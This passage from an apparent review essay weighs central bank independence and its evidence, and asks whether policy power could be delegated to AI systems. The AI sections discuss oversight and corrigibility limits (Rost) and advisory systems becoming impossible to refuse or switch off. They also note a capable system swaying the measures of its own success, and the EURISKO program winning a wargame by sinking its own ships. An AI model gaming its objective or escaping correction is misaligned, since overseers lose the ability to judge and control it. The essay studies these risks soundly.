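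Dozens of governments copied one another in making their central banks independent, so the number of countries that have done so is weak evidence that delegation works, though the copying does not show that the idea is wrong. Anyone proposing a new unelected decision-maker should therefore expect to show that it works for the task in question.

Riles examines how governments described central banking to the public after adopting the model. The official account presents central bankers as "a community apart", experts whose work resembles science more than politics. In practice, they argue with finance ministries and answer to legislatures, and during the 2008 crisis the Fed worked closely with the Treasury. Riles thinks this political work is necessary and often good. But because the official account omits it, people feel betrayed when they discover it, and politicians can attack the bank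 for doing its job. She therefore rejects many defenders' premise that a central bank is legitimate because it stands apart from politics.

Better communication, the usual answer to this objection, will not help much if the basic account of who makes the decisions is incomplete. In January 2016, a bill to let a congressional watchdog examine the Fed's interest-rate decisions failed in the Senate. Its supporters included the libertarian Rand Paul and the socialist Bernie Sanders, who both complained of close ties between the Fed and Wall Street. Fed officials mostly replied that monetary policy was too technical for Congress and would suffer from political pressure.

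Japanese voters seemed to care less about the boundary. Shinzo Abe campaigned in 2012 on a promise to make the Bank of Japan do more to revive the economy. Inflation did not reach its 2 percent target within the promised two years, but his party kept winning elections. Those victories had many causes and do not prove that voters wanted political control of the bank, but they suggest that a government can openly pressure a central bank without losing popularity. Riles's argument is a reason for any delegate not to claim to be neutral if its work will not be.

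### Independence as a matter of degree

Central bank independence has several dimensions, and some philosophers and economists treat it as a matter of degree. Both sides of the debate sometimes write as if a central bank must be either independent or under political control. Morris describes a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper by Tobias Adrian and colleagues that lists ten features to examine. By its standards, the Reserve Bank of Australia is independent in some respects and not in others.

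| Feature | Arrangement in Australia | Effect on independence |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The bank controls its own | Increases it |
| Governor's term | Up to seven years, longer than the electoral cycle | Increases it |
| Governor's appointment | The treasurer decides alone | Reduces it |
| Rate-setting board | Includes the head of the Treasury, who must act independently | Reduces it somewhat |
| Aims | Several, with no clear priority for price stability | Reduces it |
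| Final authority | The government can overrule the bank in public | Reduces it |

In 2023, the government proposed abolishing its power to overrule the bank, but the attempt failed. Under the reform that took effect in March 2025, members of the rate-setting board are not subject to direction from anyone, except that the government can still overrule the bank.

Morris values the override partly because the threat of it makes the government and the central bank talk. In one of her examples, Paul Keating, a Labor leader, says he once used the threat to get the bank to raise interest rates, which counts against the theory that politicians always want them lower. In another, from 1982, John Howard, then the treasurer, wanted the bank to release money that commercial banks had to deposit with it, on condition that they lent it to home buyers. The outgoing governor warned of a "civil war" between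 the bank and the government, but Howard insisted and the bank eventually agreed. A defender of independence would say the law should prevent this kind of favour to a group of voters.

A legislature that treats central bank independence as a matter of degree can judge each control over the bank by whether it would let politicians create surprise inflation. A power to change the interest rate without notice would let them do so, but a law forbidding the bank to buy the bonds of heavily polluting companies would not, provided the bank had enough other bonds to buy. The legislature could also have a specialist committee review the bank's choice of tools. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested letting two-thirds of the legislature remove the head of the bank if a disagreement persisted.

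The same reasoning would allow a government to give any unelected delegate wide discretion over one decision and much less over another. This would meet many of Stiglitz's and Monnet's concerns, since the government could keep for itself the decisions with the clearest winners and losers. It would satisfy Downey only if legislators used their powers regularly.

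## Three views on giving such power to AI systems

The arguments about central banks depend on legislators being able to understand, at least roughly, what an unelected official is doing. An AI system might one day reason about the economy far better than its overseers, and writers disagree about what should follow. Some would delegate policy decisions to AI systems and control them with rules like those for government agencies. Others doubt that a system far more capable than its overseers could legitimately hold binding power, meaning power to make decisions that take effect without a person's approval. A third group takes a middle position and would let AI systems advise but leave important decisions to people.

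### Extending delegation

Legislatures create agencies because they lack the time and knowledge to do the work themselves, so they cannot easily tell whether an agency is doing it well. An agency may also drift from its purpose, for instance by growing too close to the industry it regulates. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that AI systems pose the same two problems and that American administrative law has dealt with them in agencies for decades. He asks whether AI systems should help decide how to govern AI, but the controls he describes could also apply to a system that set interest rates.

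Congress may delegate only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit about major questions. Caputo suggests that people should keep close control of some choices, such as how much risk from an AI system is too much. In monetary policy, the inflation target would be an obvious candidate. Agencies also lack the last word on what their mandates mean. American courts used to defer to an agency's reading of its statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. By the same reasoning, an AI system told to pursue "price stability" should not decide for itself what that means.

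Other controls concern procedure. Courts check that an agency considered all the evidence and gave the reasons it acted on, not justifications invented afterwards. A judge can see that an agency ignored half the studies even without knowing whether its limit on some chemical is correct. Agencies must also publish proposed rules and let people comment on them. Caputo thinks public comment makes decisions more legitimate and better informed, because the people a rule affects often know things the agency does not.

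He adds that AI systems may be easier to inspect than officials. Researchers can study a model's internal workings and read the reasoning it writes out before answering, but they cannot examine a central banker's brain to find out why she voted for a rate rise. Whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer is an open question, and Caputo says only that such methods "could" provide a better guarantee than human agencies offer.

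His examples are more cautious than his general argument. An AI system might do the research for setting a risk threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. A system might decide how a company divides its safety testing, but need human approval for very large changes. Under a similar arrangement, a central bank could let a system move the interest rate by a quarter of a point and require a committee to approve anything larger.

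The main difficulty is that procedural review works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad reason. Judges know less about chemistry than an environmental agency does, but outside chemists can help them. If no outside expert could follow an AI system's analysis, a court could confirm that the system had given reasons but not that the reasons were good.

### Writing the delegation in code

In *Digital Delegation Doctrine*, Jack Solowey (2019) asks whether a legislature could leave less to the agent's judgment. The paper starts with a tariff law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1928, in the case that established the "intelligible principle" test. Congress wanted tariffs to offset differences in production costs, so it told the president to adjust the rates as costs changed. If an article cost $10 to make in the United States and $7 abroad, the tariff should be $3.

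Solowey compares this with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm. An algorithm takes inputs, produces an output and finishes after a finite number of steps. Each step is unambiguous and simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Solowey argues that a statute with these features would satisfy the Court's test, and that code could express it more exactly than English, which is often ambiguous.

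Solowey's main case is central banking. If households held electronic money in accounts at the central bank, software could change the interest on those accounts, or pay money into them, whenever inflation or demand crossed a threshold that Congress had chosen. The program could follow Friedman's rule of fixed money growth or a more responsive rule such as Taylor's. Unlike a written rule, which officials must be willing to follow, the program would run without their agreement. Solowey even imagines Congress hiring software engineers to work alongside the staff who draft its laws.

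He accepts that this would not remove the need for trust. Someone has to translate the policy into code, and a policy expert who cannot read code may not notice a mistake or a deliberate change. The translation gets harder as the policy becomes less numerical, and he thinks it would almost certainly fail for ideas such as fairness. This limit matters more for taxes than for interest rates, because people argue about taxes largely in terms of fairness.

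Solowey's program also carries out a fixed rule, so it has no more discretion than Friedman's computer. His argument does not easily apply to an AI policy designer. A trained neural network would arguably meet Knuth's definition, because it is a very long series of exact arithmetic steps. But a legislator could not tell from those steps how the network would respond to a jump in oil prices. Code makes a delegation more exact for the legislature only if someone can predict what the code will do.

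In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) consider laws that contain a learning system, such as a pollution limit that adjusts itself as factories and their customers change their behaviour. They argue that writing the system's cost function, the formula that scores its errors during training, would require legislators to state the goal and the trade-offs precisely, and the public could then argue about them. Officials would also have less room to neglect the goal or substitute their own.

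But they warn that human judgment would move to the design stage, where the people affected may never see it. Engineers would decide which data mattered, and an industry that once lobbied the regulator could try to influence the engineers instead. A law that keeps updating itself might also let a legislative majority govern long after it had lost power. Defenders of central bank independence might welcome this effect, but critics such as Downey would see it as a more durable form of the original democratic problem.

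### Refusing binding power

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) makes the most systematic case against giving binding power to an AI system far more capable than its overseers. Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled think in roughly comparable ways. He proposes six tests and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one. He tries each test on an existing institution, then applies all six to an imagined AI system with superhuman abilities and a limited role in government.

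| Test | What it asks | Existing case | Result for the superhuman system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Risk scores in criminal sentencing | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it disclose, answer and face consequences? | Central banks | Fails, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators and emergency powers | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
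| Non-domination | Can people contest its power, however well it behaves? | European Commission | Structural failure; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it hold only the powers that lower levels of government cannot use effectively? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure; better design might help |

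Central banks are his example of accountability that works. They publish minutes, testify to legislators and can lose their leaders through the appointments process. Legislators and their staff economists know enough to judge whether a bank is meeting its target and whether its explanations make sense, so disclosure, answerability and sanctions work as separate checks. A secretive bank may still have to answer to a committee, and a governor who evades the committee's questions may still lose the job.

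Rost argues that all three checks fail together when there is a large capability gap, meaning a difference in knowledge and reasoning, between the system and its overseers. Legislators could read the system's published reasoning without understanding it, question the system without being able to judge its answers, and threaten to replace it without knowing when replacement was justified.

Suppose that three checks each catch 70 percent of serious errors. If the checks work independently, an error escapes all three 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all depend on the same ability to judge the system and fail together, an error escapes 30 percent of the time, and adding a fourth check of the same kind would not reduce that figure.

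Four of the six tests fail for reasons Rost calls structural, meaning they would fail however engineers built the system. On legitimacy, he distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning they could not follow even with full access. The sentencing case, which reached Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016, involved the first problem, because the company that made the risk score kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider the score but not to let it determine a sentence. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might reveal hidden reasoning, but they would not make it simple enough for a citizen to assess.

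The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. Legislators can change a central bank's mandate, and occasionally do, but a legal right to override a superhuman system would mean little if nobody could make the system comply.

The system fails the test for subsidiarity, the principle that the lowest effective level of government should act, because its success would keep enlarging its role. Legislatures might hand over another task each time it did well, and in a crisis it might act outside its mandate and receive approval afterwards. It fails the resilience test because one system doing so much would be a single point of failure. Rost thinks that several systems checking each other might solve this problem, and that independent courts might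 enforce the limits on the system's mandate.

Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job rather than rebelling, which makes his argument harder to dismiss than a general fear of AI. He also takes seriously the reply that good results would justify the system's power. To know that the results were good, overseers would need measures of success they could evaluate themselves. A highly capable system might influence those measures, or might be the only one able to tell whether they still captured what people cared about. New Zealand's central bank raised a mild version of this problem in the 1990s, when it drew attention to an inflation figure that it had constructed itself.

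### How far Rost's argument reaches

These conclusions apply to systems far more capable than any human institution across a wide range of tasks. Rost does not set an exact threshold, but he calls the gap "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough to keep the checks working. Below that point, he allows that people can judge an authority by its record without following all its reasoning, as they already do with central banks and public health agencies. An AI system that set interest rates might therefore be acceptable if economists could check its results.

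He does not treat this as a permanent exemption, because the checks could start to fail together if a system improved faster than the tools for understanding it. He also suggests restricting AI systems to areas where people can assess the outcomes. This would favour monetary policy, which has regular inflation figures, over taxation.

One objection is that the tests guarantee the result, because if legitimacy requires citizens to understand their rulers, a ruler defined as beyond understanding must fail. Rost replies that the tests do not condemn every institution, since central banks largely pass the one on accountability. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it does not answer the objection, which concerns superhuman systems. His better reply is to ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the system or with a theory that never had to consider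 such a system. On that reading, two of the failures are unanswered questions in political philosophy.

Rost is also unsure how to classify the argument he draws from central banks. He lists the accountability failure as one that better tools for understanding AI might fix, but adds that this label may understate how deep the problem is. If Caputo is right about inspection, this part of Rost's case is the most likely to weaken.

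### Advice without decision

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, sorts tasks by how well an AI system could learn them. In a game like chess, the goal is clear, the rules never change and a system can practise as often as it likes. Danielsson, in *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, places a central bank's tasks on a scale that starts from there:

- Running payment systems, monitoring the economy and enforcing detailed rules on banks suit AI best, because there is plenty of data and the same situations recur.
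- Forecasting inflation and recommending an ordinary interest-rate decision are harder, but a long history of research gives a system a lot to learn from. AI might eventually do this work better than people.
- Responding to a financial crisis or rapidly rising inflation should stay with people, who may have to choose new goals while experts disagree and past data offer little guidance.

Financial crises are rare, which makes them hard to learn from. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database in which a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. Danielsson and Uthemann would ask, among other things, whether an AI system has enough data to learn from and whether the rules it must follow stay fixed.

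Danielsson also expects an AI system's instructions to be incomplete, like those of the robot that might knock over a vase. In the 1980s, an AI program called EURISKO won a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could manoeuvre better. A committee brings together people with different experience, while a single AI system has one picture of the world. A legislature can also ask a prospective central banker what she would do in a crisis and why, and can dismiss her if she fails. It may be able to question and replace an AI system too, but Danielsson writes that "it will not care".

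His dividing line is hard to apply to monetary policy because decisions fall on both sides of it. By his standard, AI could safely recommend the ordinary monthly decision, and perhaps one day make it, but not the response to a sudden rise in inflation. Someone would have to notice when the economy had moved from one condition to the other. If that job fell to the AI system, it would have to detect that its own forecasts were becoming unreliable.

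### The duty to give one's own reasons

Lawyers have a separate argument for keeping the decision with people. Public bodies must give proper reasons for what they do, and their actions must be proportionate to their aims. Liu, Gullo and Bechara, three lawyers at the International Monetary Fund, conclude in their post *AI and Central Banks* that a central bank remains responsible for every decision, even when it relies heavily on an AI system's output or the system turns out to be flawed. They compare this to outsourcing, where a bank that hires a cloud-computing firm is still answerable for its core functions.

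Some people think a central bank should be able to explain, in terms outsiders can easily understand, how it used an AI system and how far the output influenced its decision. They do not consider "the model recommended it" an adequate reason. The bank's policy committee would have to say why it accepted the recommendation, which it can do only if it understands the recommendation and could have rejected it. People who hold this view also want auditors to examine the system regularly and staff to be able to switch it off.

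*AI and Central Banks* deals with central banks' duties under existing law. Where no constitution or treaty prevents it, a legislature might be able to change that law and give an AI system direct control of the interest rate. That would weaken the legal argument, but the reason for the duties would remain. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people recognise authority as legitimate when it appears reasoned and when they can see who made the decision and who will answer for it. A decision without an understandable justification looks arbitrary even if it is correct. Agencies that automate in ways that weaken explanation, participation and appeal therefore risk what the paper calls "governance by no one".

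Current practice fits the advisory model. In *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues distinguish AI "copilots", which help central bank staff, from AI "agents", which carry out particular tasks and can replace staff. Central banks already use copilots in their daily work. The ECB's Governing Council still sets interest rates, but four of the bank's economists disclosed in April that a machine-learning model had been part of the analysis behind its monetary policy decisions since the end of 2022, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026).

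### Can advice stay advice?

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that this arrangement, which many central bankers would choose, will last. An institution that gets good advice from a system comes to trust it and stops maintaining the expertise needed to disagree. The system might also present the decision as a choice between one sensible option and several disastrous ones, as human advisers sometimes do, so the committee would keep its vote but have no real alternative. Eventually, switching the system off might seem too dangerous because nobody else could do its work.

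In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) expect banks' own AI systems to shorten panics from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Waiting for a person to approve emergency lending could then make a crisis worse, and the banks' systems might start withdrawing money sooner if they expected a slow response. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose lending that starts automatically when market indicators reach certain levels. They also suggest that a central bank's AI system might choose the intervention itself, either automatically or under human supervision.

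The automatic lending is compatible with human control, because people would choose the triggers and limits in advance. It resembles Solowey's program and offers the kind of commitment that Kydland and Prescott wanted. Letting an AI system choose the intervention is harder to reconcile with Danielsson's earlier view that people should handle crises. The 2025 paper warns that AI is least reliable when the most important decisions arise. Its answer seems to be that people may be too slow to do better. That argument would not apply to interest rates or taxes, because a committee has weeks to set a rate and a parliament has months to pass a budget.

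Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, reject the idea that an AI system is always just a tool. They treat some advanced systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. They do not consider these systems persons, but think they have real power over what happens. They note that the legal standards for delegation, reason-giving and judicial review still assume human officials. An "adviser" whose advice nobody could refuse would therefore exercise power those standards were not written to control. They propose that the four actors check one another, much as constitutions separate the powers of government.

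### The questions in dispute

None of these writers proposes that an AI system should choose its own goals, and most accept some use of AI for analysis and advice. Their disagreements about binding power, together with the doubts about central banks themselves, leave seven questions:

1. Did independence lower inflation? If low inflation had other causes, central banks are weaker evidence for delegating to anyone.
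2. Can a legislature write the goal down completely enough? Solowey thinks code can do this for numerical policies, while Danielsson expects any set of instructions to leave something out.
3. Why did elected politicians keep control of taxation? A more capable delegate would matter if the reason was a lack of expertise, but not if taxation is a choice that citizens must make for themselves.
4. How well do AI systems set interest rates and taxes, especially in conditions unlike those they learned from?
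5. Can overseers judge a decision from the reasons that accompany it? Caputo's controls depend on this, and Rost thinks a large enough capability gap makes it impossible.
6. What could do the work of appointment, dismissal and reputation if the delegate does not care about keeping its job?
7. Would the public accept economic rules from an AI system, even one that performed well?

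## Does independence lower inflation?

Inflation differs widely between countries. Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, report that between 1973 and 1994 prices rose by an average of 2 percent a year in the Central African Republic and 127 percent a year in Brazil. If protecting central banks from politicians lowers inflation, as its defenders claim, it should explain some of this difference. To test the claim, economists first had to score numerically how independent each country's law made its central bank.

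### Scoring a central bank

Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini published an influential index of central bank independence in rich countries in 1991. They scored political independence on how a country appoints the bank's board, the bank's formal responsibilities, and how the bank and the government share decisions on monetary policy. They scored economic independence on whether the bank has to finance the government's debt.

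Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They gave each law up to 16 marks between 0 and 1 and combined them with these weights:

| Part of the law | Weight | What earns a 1 | What earns a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | A term of more than eight years; no provision for dismissal | A term of less than four years; the government can dismiss at will |
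| Policy | 0.15 | The bank alone makes monetary policy | The bank has no say |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Price stability is the main or only aim, and the bank has the final word in a conflict | The stated aims leave out price stability |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | The law forbids it | The law sets no limit |

If a country lengthens its central bank governor's term from five years to nine, one of the four scores for the governor rises from 0.5 to 1, and the whole index rises by 0.025. If a country with no limit on direct loans to the government bans them, the index rises by 0.15, six times as much.

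A central bank scores higher on objectives if the law makes price stability its only aim, even though such a law reduces what Debelle and Fischer called goal independence. Cukierman and colleagues accept that this part of the score measures how conservative the bank's instructions are, in Rogoff's sense, not how independent it is.

Scoring laws also takes judgment, so two indices can score the same law differently. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) quotes Mangano's comparison of the two indices, which share nine criteria and 17 countries. Mangano found significant differences of interpretation in almost a third of the scores. In nearly 60 percent of the countries, the indices disagree about whether the law lets the central bank buy debt directly from the government.

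Newer indices cover more countries and track changes in the law over time. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* scores 154 countries from 1972 to 2017. Garriga's *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset* adds almost 100 countries that earlier studies usually left out, and finds many reforms that reduced independence. It also finds that the links between independence and inflation, unemployment or growth vary greatly depending on which countries are included.

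### The first comparisons

The best-known study, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), found that among 16 rich countries, those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. It found little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence seemed to lower inflation without slowing growth or raising unemployment.

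The inflation-bias model predicts most of this, because in that model the extra inflation creates no jobs on average. But Rogoff's conservative banker should also have made output more variable, and Alesina and Summers did not find that. One explanation is that independent banks are more patient than governments but care no less about jobs. Sixteen countries may also be too few to reveal a modest effect.

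Cukierman and colleagues found a similar link among industrial countries. They estimated that if one such country had 8 percent inflation, another scoring 0.3 higher on the legal index of independence would have about 6 percent. The limits on lending to the government accounted for this result. The scores for the governor, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant, so the evidence is stronger for stopping governments from borrowing newly created money than for protecting the person who sets interest rates.

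In developing countries, legal independence made no measurable difference to inflation. Argentina, Peru and Nicaragua had above-average scores for legal independence and some of the highest inflation in the world, while Morocco and Qatar had low scores and very low inflation. How often the central bank governor changed did predict inflation. In a country with 10 percent inflation, replacing the governor every two years instead of every five was associated with inflation of about 21 percent.

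Frequent changes of governor may be a result of inflation as well as a cause. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more changes of governor in the next, and that more changes predicted higher inflation. They describe a vicious circle in which inflation damages the bank's standing and a weaker bank allows more inflation.

### Does something else explain both?

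Adam Posen argued that independence lasts only where a powerful group wants low inflation, and that the financial sector is usually that group. In his test, as Campillo and Miron summarise it, his index of the financial sector's opposition to inflation predicted both independence and low inflation. Once he allowed for this opposition, independence no longer predicted inflation. On this view, a law protecting the central bank is a sign that a country already has strong opponents of inflation.

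Campillo and Miron's results give little support to Posen's explanation or to the claim that independence lowers inflation. They compared 62 countries, 18 of them rich. Among the rich countries, a score 0.3 higher on the legal index was associated with annual inflation 2.2 percentage points lower. When they controlled for eight other characteristics, including past inflation, government debt, political instability and the share of imports in the economy, the difference in inflation shrank to about one point, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Imports and debt predicted inflation much better than independence did.

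Campillo and Miron's test could easily have missed a real effect, because it estimated ten numbers from only 18 countries. It also controlled for average inflation from 1948 to 1972. Central bank laws change slowly, and if independence had already lowered inflation in those years, this control would have removed part of the effect of independence.

Another problem is that some of the early studies mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, according to *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a Congressional Research Service review for the US Congress. Until 1971, most rich countries fixed their currencies against the dollar, which left their central banks little freedom whatever the law allowed. Alesina and Summers's inflation averages run from 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart of their data, so about half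 of the period falls before 1971.

Romelli found that governments tend to make central banks more independent after high inflation, when they receive a loan from the International Monetary Fund, or when they join a currency union. Inflation often falls from a peak even without reform, so a reform passed at the peak can look more effective than it was.

### What happened after reforms

Comparing the same country before and after a reform removes some of these difficulties, because its culture and industries change slowly. Acemoglu and colleagues made this comparison for 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, controlling for changes that affected all of them in the same year. Across the whole sample, inflation fell slightly after reforms, but not by enough to rule out chance.

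They then sorted the countries by how tightly their constitutions and legislatures constrained the executive. In countries with strong constraints, reform had no visible effect. Inflation in Britain, for example, was already low before the Bank of England became independent. In countries with weak constraints, reform usually had no clear effect either. Zimbabwe passed a law in 1995 that gave its central bank its own budget and made controlling inflation its only aim, but President Mugabe later resorted to hyperinflation to pay his supporters.

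The reforms seemed to work in the middle group, which included Colombia, Greece and Uruguay. Among countries that reformed, the estimated fall in inflation for this group was 24 points at the sample's average inflation rate of 58 percent. A few hyperinflations raise that average, and the median was 8 percent. At 8 percent inflation, the same estimate would imply falling prices, so it is more informative about countries that had very high inflation than about typical ones.

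Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that inflation in the middle group had generally been falling before the reforms. But it was already falling in some of these countries, and Argentina had fixed its currency to the dollar shortly before its reform. The researchers also could not reliably show that reform worked better in the middle group than in countries with weak constraints. They warn against reading these correlations as proof of cause.

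They also found that government spending rose in the middle group, by about 1 percent of national income soon after reform and by 5 percent in the long run, although this result was less robust. They call this the seesaw effect, in which politicians who lose control of money turn to spending instead. Colombia's central bank became independent in 1991. A few years later, President Samper was trying to avoid impeachment and could not use cheap central bank credit to win support, so he gave large pay rises to public employees, especially teachers. A government that handed interest rates to an AI system could also raise spending instead.

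### When politicians put pressure on the bank

A government can pressure a central bank without changing the law that makes it independent. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about 10 percent faced political pressure in an average year. Legal independence did not prevent this pressure, which was nearly always for looser policy and was associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

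*Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* uses similar reports and finds that interest rates fell and inflation rose after public pressure from populist governments, but not after pressure from other governments. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* points out that the same governor may stay in office throughout. Researchers who count only dismissals will therefore miss some of this pressure.

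The legal record is more reassuring. Romelli counted 35 reforms that increased independence after 2016 and only seven that reduced it, according to the Frankfurt research institute IMFS (2026) in its announcement of a survey by Sylvester Eijffinger and Jakob de Haan.

None of these studies shows what would have happened without the pressure, since politicians may press hardest when the economy is already in trouble. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) tries to get around this problem by using one episode in which historians know the politician's motive well. Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to cut interest rates because he wanted to win re-election in 1972.

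Drechsel found more than 800 meetings and calls with Fed officials in the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 and Clinton six. A president might call the chairman for advice in a recession, so the number alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore built a statistical model in which the meetings, interest rates, prices, output and government finances all depend on their own and each other's past values. He defined a political pressure shock as an unexplained movement that increases meetings, lowers interest rates and raises prices, and he required it to be the main cause of the surge in meetings in the second half of 1971.

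A shock that adds ten meetings in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Nixon and Burns met or spoke 34 times in those six months. Half of that is 17, so Drechsel multiplies 4 percent by 1.7 and concludes that half of Nixon's pressure would raise prices by about 7 percent over a decade. He found no clear effect on output or unemployment.

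The model assumes that prices rise in the first six months, so only the size and persistence of the increase are findings. The estimated long-run effect on prices is close to zero and very uncertain without the condition about 1971. Even with it, the estimates at some horizons are clearly positive only if judged by a 68 percent range, and many economists would prefer 90 or 95 percent. Drechsel got similar results when he also used Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that something peculiar to 1971 explains them. Even by his estimate, political pressure explains only part of the inflation that doubled American prices between 1971 and 1981.

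*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) covers 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies from 2000 to 2024. If a change broke with normal procedure or there were signs of the government's displeasure or favour, all three authors read news reports about it and decided whether the motive was political. In Argentina in 2015, for example, the incoming president said the governor was unqualified and named a replacement.

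After political changes of governor, short-term interest rates fell, and both inflation and expected inflation rose. The effects were stronger when the new governor was willing to coordinate with the finance ministry and favoured unconventional tools. Long-term inflation expectations rose only in those cases, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years. In countries where most changes of governor were political, long-term expectations were about one percentage point above the bank's target. Bolhuis and colleagues found no such relationship with the legal indices of independence.

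Unlike Drechsel, they also found that growth rose for a while. Their sample is more recent and includes 17 emerging economies, but neither study shows which of these differences matters. If the boost to growth is real, politicians have something to gain by interfering, as the inflation-bias model assumes, whereas Drechsel's result implies that interfering brings them no growth.

In Turkey, President Erdoğan, who maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. In the last four months of 2021, the bank cut its interest rate from 19 to 14 percent, although inflation was already close to 20 percent. Inflation reached 36 percent by the end of the year and more than 85 percent in October 2022. According to a 2024 article from Michigan State University, Turkey and Argentina curtailed their central banks' independence and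 had more bouts of high inflation.

The war in Ukraine made energy more expensive in 2022, but Turkish inflation had nearly doubled before the invasion, so energy prices cannot be the whole explanation. Turkey was earlier among the countries where inflation fell sharply around the time of a central bank reform. Its experience is good evidence that forcing a bank to cut rates during high inflation makes inflation worse, which few economists doubted. It is weaker evidence about the effects of milder interference in a country with low inflation.

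### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Prices then rose quickly in the United States, Britain and the euro area, all of which had independent central banks. Marginal Revolution's blog post *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study of 37 advanced economies. The study found that in the decades before the surge, central banks did better in countries with good institutions generally, and independence made no significant difference. It also found that countries' inflation in 2022 depended mainly on how much they imported from Russia and how fast they grew after the pandemic.

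This does not refute the case for independence. In the model with shocks, even the ideal inflation contract let inflation rise after a bad shock, because preventing the rise would have put too many people out of work. Independence should stop inflation from becoming permanent, so a better test is whether people kept expecting low inflation. In Bolhuis and colleagues' data, which run to 2024, long-term inflation expectations stayed close to target in countries without political changes of governor.

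But the surge weakens the popular argument that independence kept inflation low. If imported gas and a fast recovery could raise inflation everywhere, cheap imports and the absence of large shocks may have kept it low before, and central banks may have received too much credit. The study of 37 economies cannot show how much credit they deserve, because most of those countries had independent central banks by 2022, leaving few dependent ones for comparison.

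### What would settle the dispute

The evidence supports a narrower claim than defenders of independence usually make. Politicians who take control of interest rates tend to get higher inflation, as Nixon, Turkey and the changes of governor all suggest. Whether a law can keep politicians out depends on the rest of the political system. Among rich countries with strong legislatures and courts, nobody has shown convincingly how much inflation a more independent bank would prevent.

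Ideally, researchers would study countries that made their central banks independent for reasons unrelated to inflation. Countries joining the euro come closest, because membership required independence whether or not they had high inflation. But they also gave up their own currencies, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Reforms made in return for IMF loans pose a similar problem, since the loans usually come with demands for spending cuts.

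Data on private pressure would help too. Drechsel could count meetings because American presidents' schedules are public, and comparable records from other countries would show whether his result holds outside the United States. To test Posen's theory, researchers would need surveys of what voters and banks thought about inflation before each reform. Posen would be right if inflation fell only where opposition to it was already strong, whereas a fall even where opposition was weak would suggest the law had a larger effect.

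### Why the result does not transfer to an AI system

No country has let an AI system set its interest rate, so there is no inflation record to compare. The studies compare human officials who have more or less protection from politicians. If protected officials do produce lower inflation, part of the reason may be their training, their careers or their fear of disgrace, which the same legal protection would not give an AI system.

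Some of the evidence applies whether a committee or an AI system sets interest rates. A ban on central bank lending to the government stops it from paying its bills with new money, and such limits accounted for most of Cukierman and colleagues' results for industrial countries. Zimbabwe's experience also applies, because a president who can ignore the law on central banks can ignore a law on AI systems.

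Pressure on an AI system would also be harder to study. Drechsel could count meetings between politicians and central bankers, but a minister would have no reason to meet repeatedly with an AI system. Researchers could instead count changes to the system's objective and data, but only if the government had to publish them.

Even a good record for an AI system in several countries might be weaker evidence than it seemed. Committees in 30 countries will make partly different mistakes, so we can learn something about delegation in general by comparing them. But if those countries used copies of the same AI system, they might all make the same mistake in the same month. A good year in all 30 would then be closer to one successful trial than to 30, because a shock that the system handled badly could affect every country at once.

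## Narrow and broad mandates

The studies of independence and inflation concern the goal that is easiest to measure. Legislatures also care about employment, the safety of banks and much else, and have to decide how much of this to write into a central bank's mandate. Tucker wants a settled goal that legislators can state and the public can monitor. But if an agent has several tasks and only one can be measured clearly, rewarding success on that one can do harm.

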